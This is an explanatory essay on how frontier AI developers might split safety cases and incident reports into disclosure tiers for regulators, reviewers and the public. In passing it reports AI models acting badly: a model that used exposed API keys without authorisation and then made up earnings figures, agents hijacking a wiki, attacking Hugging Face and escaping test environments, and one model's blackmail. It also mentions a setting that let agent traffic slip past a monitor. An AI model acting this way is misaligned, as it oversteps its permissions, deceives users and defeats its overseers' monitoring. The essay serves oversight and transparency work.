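# Who May See What: Disclosure Tiers for AI Safety Cases and Incident Reports

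## Safety cases, incident reports and the people who want to read them

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write safety cases, which explain why a system is safe enough to use, and incident reports, which describe what has gone wrong. Regulators, outside experts, journalists and members of the public all have reasons to want these documents. But the full texts can contain trade secrets and hazardous information, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm or defeat a safeguard. Somebody therefore has to decide which readers get which parts, and on what terms.

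### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular AI system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not lead developers to examine their own systems as a whole, and the safety case developed as the alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the practice could work for frontier models. Discussion in this field generally starts from that paper, though it cites slightly earlier work from the same year.

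A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. (Buhl and colleagues call the claim an "objective" and put the assumptions under "scope", the conditions in which the case holds.) Their own short example concerns a model open to anyone with a free online account:

- Claim: in any year, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.
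- Argument: the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a red line for each of several dangerous capabilities.
- Evidence: test results together with the scripts that produced them, a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.
- Assumptions: after release the model will not improve beyond a set margin, which allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Once the model passes that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

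The paper offers this as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems. None of the listed evidence measures a probability of one in ten million, so the argument has to infer that figure from test scores. A sceptical reader would most want to inspect that inference.

The reader of a safety case is meant to presume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must explain why its test results are enough, so a folder of results or a checklist of good practices does not meet that standard. Withholding even one assumption from the argument may leave the reader unable to tell whether the conclusion follows, whereas the reader of a list of results who loses one row still has the others.

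Safety cases are used across industries, but their effectiveness is less certain than this might suggest. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also cite critics who say that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write and review. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the discussion of frontier AI safety cases "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations. They define safety cases as structured and "defensible" arguments, which presupposes that someone else is able to challenge them.

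### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers publish three other kinds of document that a newcomer could mistake for a safety case. If a developer tests whether its model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the score may appear in all three, for a different purpose in each.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. In it, the developer sets in advance the score at which it will add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared three companies' policies and found that all included conditions for halting development and deployment. All three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

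A system card is released with a model and describes its tests and scores, safeguards and known problems. In a risk report, the developer estimates how large the risks from its systems are, whether or not it concludes that they are acceptable. Only a safety case commits the developer to the conclusion that a particular model, given its scores and safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use.

A developer can fully comply with its own framework even if the framework sets the wrong thresholds. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a safety case to show compliance, justify the thresholds, and explain why a system that stays below them poses no unacceptable risk.

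### Incident reports and near misses

An incident report describes a past event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a reporting scheme that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026. The reports cover what happened, any harms, and how the company discovered the behaviour. In one of the first six cases, a user asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach online services) and used them without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as real.

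A near miss is an event that came close to causing harm or breaking a control but did not. The line between a near miss and an incident is a matter of choice, and it determines how much is reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to count any forbidden action a model attempts as a misalignment incident, even if a safeguard stops the attempt or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Under a narrower rule, a blocked escape would count as a safeguard working as intended, and might not be reported beyond the team that saw it.

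Incident reports and safety cases need different kinds of checking. An incident report mainly states what a system did at a certain time, which an investigator with the logs can confirm or refute. A safety case is a forecast, so its author can describe every test accurately and still be wrong, because the system may meet conditions that the tests did not cover. An incident report covers only one event, however, and gives very little evidence of how often such events occur. OpenAI attached that warning to its six reports.

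The two kinds of document are also related, because an incident can show that an assumption in a safety case is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored access in a limited form. Someone who had read only the original test results could not have known that they were incomplete.

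In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, says that an aviation safety investigation aims to establish what happened and prevent a repeat, rather than to assign blame or liability. A regulator with the power to fine may want to use an AI incident report to assign blame or liability, and a developer who expects a fine has a reason to write less in it.

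### Four audiences

Regulators use safety cases and incident reports to decide whether to license a system or penalise a developer that has broken its duties, where the law gives them those powers. Outside reviewers, who may be auditors, evaluators or researchers, check the developer's confidential material under agreed terms. A summary alone is of little use to them because they might need to rerun a test or compare the summary with the raw logs.

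In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Journalists and the public have no role in these steps.

Journalists often look for what official accounts leave out. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be a fair reading of its own criteria, but outsiders could not challenge those criteria until a reporter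 found the case. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, draws on internal messages of a kind that no formal disclosure would include. In them, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI replied that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

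Members of the public have to decide whom to trust when they choose a product, judge a company's claims or vote for a policy. Few of them could check a safety case even if they had the full text, and developers sometimes publish figures that no outsider can check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI published its models' scores on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and proposed it as a basis for common capability limits. The scores come from the company's internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

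### Disclosure tiers

A disclosure tier is a class of recipients who get the same version of a document on the same conditions. A change in the recipients, the version or the conditions makes a new tier. Two auditors who read the same full text are in different tiers if only one of them may publish her conclusions.

A result from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows why a single version of a report rarely serves everyone. In October 2026 the company reported that it had tested an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. It compared the system with outside bounty hunters it had paid to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons, using the same eight questions for both. The public can read that Anthropic considers the goal met, but to check the comparison, a reader would presumably need the questions and the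 successful attacks, which would help someone get past the filters.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs amount to a set of tiers, although the company does not use the term. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists the recipients.

| Recipient | What they get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders in research and safety | The safety case | Each of them can veto the training run |
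| Internal oversight bodies | The safety case | Access as part of their oversight role |
| Auditors | Enough access to verify the safety case | For that purpose |
| Employees | Updates on investigations; raw transcripts and samples from the misaligned model | Transcripts and samples on request, through a set channel |
| Affected third parties | Notice of the incident | As soon as possible |
| The public | Findings, post-mortem and operational changes | After the investigation ends |

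This account has no separate row for regulators. Journalists have none either and would get what the public gets. The public's row covers only incidents, and the account mentions no public version of the safety case.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Part of the pressure came from US state and EU law. As legal duties took effect, developers had to show outsiders how they met them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, relates the company's practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It uses "systemic" for the risks that either regime covers, so that a single public document serves both.

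In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the autumn Google, Meta and Anthropic had also revealed cases in which their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been irregular. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, but OpenAI decides which cases the public sees.

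Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI wanted the documentation to rise "ideally" to the level of a safety case, but called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

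The guidelines call for an account of how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague must then write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, which was Buhl and colleagues' main example. In thezvi's judgement, following the full list would put the industry far ahead of its current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

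A dispute soon followed over how far staff could share such work. On October 9 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that unclear rules weaken accountability to third parties. OpenAI responded, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had played no part. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and OpenAI relies on its own investigation.

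By November 18 OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each next stage, from research to internal use to release. It also names two bodies that may examine the company's determinations, both of which belong to OpenAI or to the foundation that oversees it. Around the start of December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom, they left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments might have.

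## When it is justified to give audiences different versions

The people whom an AI system may put at risk have a claim to know why its developer considers it safe. A developer that keeps part of the answer from them therefore needs a justification, which rests on four premises:

1. Some safety material does harm if everyone has it.
2. Giving it only to a few recipients who owe duties of confidentiality cuts the harm by more than it cuts the value of scrutiny.
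3. Those recipients will act on what they find.
4. People without access can tell that the scrutiny took place.

Restriction is justified only if all four conditions hold. If the material is harmless, the developer should publish it. If the few readers with access leak it, or miss most of what the public would have caught, restriction does more harm than good. A regulator that reads the material but does nothing adds no safety, and the public has no reason for confidence if it sees no evidence of the regulator's work. The conditions apply to each passage separately, so one page of a risk report may qualify for restriction while the next does not.

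### Grounds for withholding

Without a list of recognised harms, a developer could call anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives four reasons for redacting its public risk reports (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) but allows others. A fuller list has seven grounds, and each needs a test that can show when it does not apply to a passage.

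Trade secrecy is the justification with the clearest legal definition. US federal law, as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also of 2016, similarly requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. A training method may therefore qualify if the company has guarded it, but it does not qualify if the company's researchers have explained it at a conference.

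Some readers may still need a passage that meets the definition. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of the AI companies' past dealings with evaluators said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. When the two overlap, a confidential reader should get the passage, since sharing a secret with someone who has promised to keep it does not normally end its legal protection. Anthropic reserves the right to withhold material from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential. It expects this to be uncommon, and rules out redacting material from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

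The other six grounds are these:

- The developer's own security. This covers details that would help someone steal a model or break into the company's systems. The test is whether the detail would save an attacker real work today. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe a flaw that METR found while testing Anthropic's internal monitoring: changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic and took it past the monitor. Before a repair, that sentence helps attackers. Afterwards it is a record of how well the monitoring worked, and the ground lapses.
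- Hazardous information. The passage must give a wrongdoer significant help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, would have researchers publish their material unless doing so would materially raise the risk of misuse or certain other harms. A prompt that defeated a weapons filter would probably meet that bar. The number of prompts tried would not.
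- Test items that lose their value once published. A developer can train a model on a published question, even by accident, and later scores then mean less. The test is whether evaluators will use the item again, so retired questions can go into the public version.
- Personal data and third parties' secrets. The developer should first ask whether a job title, a pseudonym or a summary would protect the person or partner just as well. A confidentiality clause is not enough by itself, because a company could sign one to give itself a reason for silence. The clause has to protect something that belongs to the other party.
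- National security. A law or government order must forbid the release, and the developer should be able to name it. Its own opinion that a subject is delicate does not count.
- Legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts or authorities may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes, incident reports and unredacted reports once a developer has shared them. That can justify withholding a lawyer's advice, but not the event the advice was about. Legal privilege and safe harbours, which protect those who report honestly from some penalties, address the fear more directly than redaction does. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without such protection companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

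A sceptic could still object that the developer applies these tests to itself. It knows more than any reader about what the passage contains, and it benefits from judging its own case leniently. The remedy is to let someone else see the passage and overrule the developer's claim that it must be withheld. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a confidential panel checks that withheld items are sensitive enough and can move them to a more open category. Asking developers to withhold as little as possible also helps. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities, so that a researcher can publish results and methods while withholding the attack details.

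### Embarrassment and three borderline cases

Embarrassment is deliberately excluded from the list. Unlike an attack prompt, which does harm when a reader misuses it, an embarrassing finding hurts the developer when a reader understands it correctly, and the document is meant to be understood. Allowing developers to withhold findings to protect their reputation would also give them the strongest grounds for removing the most serious evidence. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control so that developers cannot remove findings simply for being unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has a term to this effect in its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI.

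Developers who argue that the public often misunderstands findings can explain them in the public version instead of leaving them out. After reports of blackmail by an Anthropic model, Fortune (2025) criticized fear-mongering headlines but still concluded that hiding problems found in testing breeds mistrust.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes a more practical argument. It suggests that where disclosure would reveal inadequate internal processes, outside reviewers can agree to keep their reviews confidential, and developers may then be more open with them. This is a reason to offer confidentiality in exchange for access, but it does not show that the public would be worse off for knowing. The paper also doubts that the remaining risk to reputation outweighs the need for the information.

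Three kinds of passage are harder to place.

If a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Publishing this failure rate reveals that persistence works, but anyone with an account could learn that by trying, and readers need the figure to judge the safety case. A breakdown by type of attack is more sensitive because attackers could use it to decide where to start. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) arranges such material by sensitivity, from a list of safeguards, through their performance figures, to filter thresholds and the classifiers' internal weights. The overall rate should usually be public and the thresholds confidential. But if the developer bans accounts after a few failed attempts, attackers cannot easily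 measure the rate themselves, and could use published rates to pick the weakest of several models. A rough range might then be better.

If a developer discloses that a model has a dangerous capability, wrongdoers learn which model to try. But everyone else learns why the safeguards matter, and nobody can judge a decision to release the model without that information. Even in the NeurIPS proposal's most restricted category, meant for material such as live tests of a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, researchers must publicly state the claim and why they cannot show the evidence. For a released model, then, the existence of the capability should be public and the method restricted. A short delay is easier to justify for an unreleased model, if the news might attract thieves before the developer has strengthened its security.

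An internal dissent is the most awkward of the three, since it may be both embarrassing and personal. The public version should include the objection unless its content falls under one of the seven grounds. It should omit the dissenter's name, and perhaps also the exact wording, because a colleague who expects to be quoted in the press may write a milder dissent. Outside reviewers should see the original so they can check that the public paraphrase has not softened it.

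### Leaks, missing readers and guarded writing

A leak makes a restricted document public without the explanations a planned release would have included. The argument depends on how much risk the extra readers add. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each of them independently had a one per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. Adding five outside reviewers with the same chance would raise it by less than one percentage point.

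The numbers are invented, and companies might reply that outsiders are riskier than staff. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, offers the opposite guess, that the people likely to do this work would leak less than employees do. Neither side offers figures. For the most dangerous material, even a small risk of a leak may be too much, and the NeurIPS proposal accepts that confidential review is sometimes not feasible. In those cases, it treats a paper whose main empirical contribution depends on the material as unsuitable for the conference as an empirical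 paper on frontier safety. The same rule for safety cases would stop a developer from basing its conclusion on evidence that nobody outside the company may see.

The loss of scrutiny is harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance what the excluded readers would have noticed. Redwood Research's website, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, gives one example. Redwood's staff were surprised when the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 seemed to mention in passing that the company trains on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers use this reasoning to look for bad intentions, and training on it could teach a model to hide them. An editor preparing a short public version could easily have cut the remark as a technical detail.

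METR ran into the same problem as a recipient of confidential information while preparing its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by the staff member who ran the project, describes what happened. METR had to justify in advance how each question bore on misalignment, and could not simply ask companies to describe their training process. For months, only a tiny group could discuss all the answers. When the redactions were finished and more colleagues could join in, they raised many new considerations. This is one participant's account, but it is direct evidence that confidentiality made the analysis worse for a time.

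Confidentiality may not make companies candid, even if people write less candidly for a large audience. In METR's case, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR saw them, and the answers read like official statements. Charnock and colleagues add that the presence of evaluators may lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. An author who knows that a public version will follow may also tone down the original.

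A better protection is to rely less on written accounts. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting reviewers test the systems, read the logs and question the staff, so that they can compare the three. Excluding other readers does less harm if several groups with different views see the full text and the developer publishes every passage it has no grounds to withhold. Under those conditions, restriction is justified for a narrow set of details, such as working attacks, but rarely for an entire document.

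### Whether confidential readers will act

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. In AI politics, the term usually comes up in disputes over who writes the rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that the White House's AI adviser accused an Anthropic co-founder of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, but disagrees with the accusation. Confidential review creates a less visible risk of capture, because a regulator that reads about a serious weakness and lets it pass will face no criticism from people who don't know the weakness exists.

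Outside reviewers face a similar pressure if they depend on the developer for access. METR and Redwood investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Less careful reviewers may feel the same pressure without disclosing it.

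The intended reader may never receive the material. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds one company's promise to share information with governments too vague, because the company says only that it "may" or will "aim to" do so.

Defenders of tiers can reply that capture also occurs where everything is public, and that the remedy is to have more than one confidential reader and give them duties. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if other mechanisms fail. Redwood suggests letting groups with a wide range of perspectives apply to review the report, and choosing among them by published criteria such as a large deposit, a number of signatures or appointment by a government.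 A group chosen by those criteria has less reason to please the developer.

These replies work only if the readers may examine the right things, because even independent readers cannot act on what lies outside their remit. According to thezvi, none of the first four evaluations that OpenAI arranged in November 2026 checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. When a developer chooses its own reviewers and can decline to invite them back, the assumption that they will act is the weakest part of the argument for tiers.

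### What people without access can tell

Charnock and colleagues list four levels of public disclosure about a review: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Saying only that a review took place does more harm than saying nothing if readers mistake a two-day visit for a thorough inspection and are falsely reassured.

Reviewers can publish a good deal about an inspection without revealing secrets. The METR and Redwood investigation was planned for two days and grew to six. The reviewers could not query the model involved, and much of their analysis relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. An outsider who knows this can decide how much weight to give the findings. Reviewers can also state who paid them, what they asked for and did not get, and whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether any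 redaction is material to their disagreements with its risk report.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI go further. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so the public learns that something is missing and roughly where. But Transluce, another of the four evaluators, will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public, according to thezvi. Outsiders may know that this work took place without being able to tell whether it found anything.

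People can use this to compare reviewers' records over time, which is also how most of them decide whether to trust an accountant or a surgeon. They still cannot confirm from it that the reviewers were right.

### Risk reports or safety cases

Redwood's post proposes basing the public version on a risk report that contains all the significant evidence about current and near-future risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and places where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. The report need not reach a conclusion about how large the risk is.

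Redwood argues against centring transparency on safety cases partly because researchers who must argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. It expects that the company probably would not stop if they failed, so they would be under pressure to make the company look good. Redwood also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry it most. Experts disagree widely about those risks, and Redwood would rather give them evidence than an advocate's conclusion. It considers the companies' own policies too weak and vague for compliance checks to be enough.

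Redwood raises a serious objection to its own view. The burden of proof should fall on developers, who can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. When evidence is scarce, "the company cannot show that its model is safe" sounds like a reason to pause, but "nobody has compelling evidence of danger" makes it seem acceptable to continue. Redwood agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not be enough to trigger strong action. It still wants developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

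It proposes strict rules for redactions. The company would publish a redaction policy in advance that allows it to remove only key intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and possibly very dangerous information. It would flag any cut that hides something important. Publicly named outside experts with no conflict of interest would check whether the company had followed the policy. Because a company can comply fully with a bad policy, the experts would also comment publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable and whether any of them removed key evidence of risk.

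A defender of safety cases can answer that the format is not inherently one-sided. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case with a table of "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and marks some as still open. One is that an AI might use strategies with no human analogue, so that comparing its abilities with a person's would understate the risk. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a framework for thinking about a system from development until after deployment, which is a broader task than defending a release.

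The quality of safety cases may also depend on who judges them. A commenter under *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* points out that the situation looks quite different if someone evaluates the case and can restrict the company's research when safety is in doubt. Redwood's prediction of bad safety cases assumes that nobody has this power. Risk reports, the format Redwood favors, are also subject to pressure, and Redwood concedes that companies may play down concerns in them.

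Redaction can damage a safety case more than a risk report, but the structure of a safety case at least shows where a step is missing. A reader of a risk report cannot easily tell what evidence the company left out. Redwood therefore needs its outside reviewers even more than the defender does.

Anthropic has moved partway toward Redwood's position. Before February 2026, the company required itself to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain threshold in AI research ability, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The rewritten policy introduced regular risk reports instead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite welcomes the reports and says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. The current policy still recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument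 for safety at each capability threshold, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard alone. The policy also promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each, but its grounds for redaction are considerably wider than Redwood's and include any "confidential business information".

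## How one safety case is split into several versions

A developer with good reason to withhold a passage still has to decide what readers will see in its place. A black bar, a one-line summary and a rounded figure can all hide the same information, but they let the reader check different things. An invented safety case illustrates the differences.

A developer wants to release a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Its safety case claims that, of all attempts to get serious help with a cyberattack, fewer than 1 in 100 will both get past the model's safeguards and escape the company's monitoring. The case has five parts:

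- A capability result: with its safeguards off, the model completed 14 of 40 simulated break-ins.
- A safeguard test: with the safeguards on, testers made 500 attempts to get harmful help, and 10 succeeded.
- A monitoring procedure: software flags suspicious conversations for staff to read. In a trial it missed 5 of 50 simulated attacks.
- A list of three unfixed weaknesses, with the steps that exploit each one.
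- The opinion of an outside reviewer who has read everything else.

The argument multiplies the two failure rates. If 2 per cent of attempts get past the safeguards and the monitoring misses 10 per cent of those, 0.2 per cent of attempts get past both, which is well below 1 in 100. This assumes that attacks that get past the safeguards are no harder to notice than the 50 in the trial.

### Six techniques

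Redaction removes marked passages and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Readers can see where something is missing and roughly how much, but not whether it mattered, so the developer should label each gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends telling readers that further evidence exists, what part it plays in the argument and, where possible, how trusted reviewers can get it. It says some details, such as the layout of internal infrastructure, may have to stay private, but warns against a public case that "silently depends" on them.

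Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe) seems to have met this standard. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong forum post, the company made clear which of its beliefs rested on redacted evidence. Redactions can also be labelled later, as when Lucas Sato, who works at METR, used an online comment to list material missing from a METR report on an OpenAI model. The list included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. Such a list seems hard to misuse, and it gives readers some idea of what they are missing.

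A summary replaces the text with a shorter account, usually written by the developer. It works for passages where almost every sentence is sensitive, but it doesn't show where something was left out. "The company monitors conversations and reviews suspicious ones" would be a true summary of the invented procedure whether the software missed 5 or 25 of 50 attacks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* relies heavily on summaries for the public. A developer might say publicly that it uses its models to write code or generate training data, and tell only trusted third parties which internal pipelines use the models.

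Aggregation replaces individual results with a total, an average or a range. The same paper proposes that developers report the share of computing that goes to internal models as an average over the month before publication. But averages can mislead. Suppose the testers in the invented case tried five types of attack 100 times each, and 9 of the 10 successes came from one type. The overall success rate is 2 per cent, but the rate is 9 per cent for that type and 0.25 per cent for the other four combined. The developer could publish the 9 per cent rate without naming the type of attack.

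A total can also reveal a figure that was meant to be withheld. If the public version gives the overall figure and an employee's conference talk gives the figures for the four harmless types, anyone can find the fifth by subtraction. Someone therefore has to compare all the versions with each other, and with what the company has already said elsewhere, before the company releases any of them.

Delayed publication gives the public the full text at a later date. It suits information that will soon stop being sensitive, such as a weakness the developer will repair within weeks. It is a poor choice for anything that bears on an immediate decision, since a reader who learns in March why a January release was safe can no longer object to the release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* requires researchers who delay to disclose at once that the material exists and why they are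 delaying it, and to set a date or condition for reconsidering, since a delay without one can become permanent unnoticed.

One option is to let a few readers inspect the full safety case without copying it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes that panel members open confidential files in a secure environment run by a partner such as a government AI institute, which would log their access and forbid local copies. Reading rooms for chemical risk data work similarly. Inspectors can check the original, but afterwards they have to rely on memory and notes, and they cannot easily rerun an analysis if a new doubt arises.

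*Lessons from External Review* recommends several rounds of questions, so that reviewers can ask for missing material before they spend time on the details. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

An outside reviewer's signed statement, which can be very short, gives the public someone else's judgement of the hidden part. In the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that, except where otherwise noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still have to trust METR that the redactions do not change its conclusions.

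A longer statement lets readers check some things themselves. The NeurIPS proposal includes an invented example in which a panel reviews a claim about weapons-related risk that rests on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but adds three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8 per cent of a sample of 200 prompts, nobody tested the model as an agent, and nobody checked whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The caveats don't reveal any prompts, but a specialist could use them to decide how far to trust the result.

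Reviewers can also show where their own argument depends on hidden material. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from Anthropic's public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions. At the other extreme, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an exit clause under which a developer could block the findings as long as the review's purpose and dates became public. Outsiders would then know only that the developer had blocked something, and they might reasonably suspect bad news, since developers have less reason to block a good review.

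Readers also need to know that all the versions come from the same original. A developer can publish a hash of the full text, which is a short code computed from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. *Epistemic Norms* asks researchers to publish hashes for their key files. If the reviewer quotes the hash in her statement, a regulator who later receives the full safety case can confirm that it is the one the reviewer examined.

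### Why the unit is the claim

If a company classifies whole documents, the most sensitive paragraph sets the level for the entire document. In the invented case, a short list of unfixed weaknesses would make the whole safety case secret, including the fact that the model completed 14 of 40 break-ins. Classifying by chapter has much the same problem. The chapter on monitoring contains the monitoring software's exact settings, which would help an attacker, but also the number of attacks the software missed, which the public needs. Each claim and piece of evidence therefore needs its own level.

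It matters a great deal whether the developer removes evidence or a step of the argument. Suppose it withholds the records of the 50 simulated attacks but still states that the monitoring missed 5 of them. Readers can't tell how realistic the trial was, but they can see the gap and reason around it: if the figure is right, does the conclusion follow? They can also ask whether anyone independent has seen the records. (The gap is visible only because the developer kept the claim. If it deletes the claim along with its evidence, readers have no way of noticing.)

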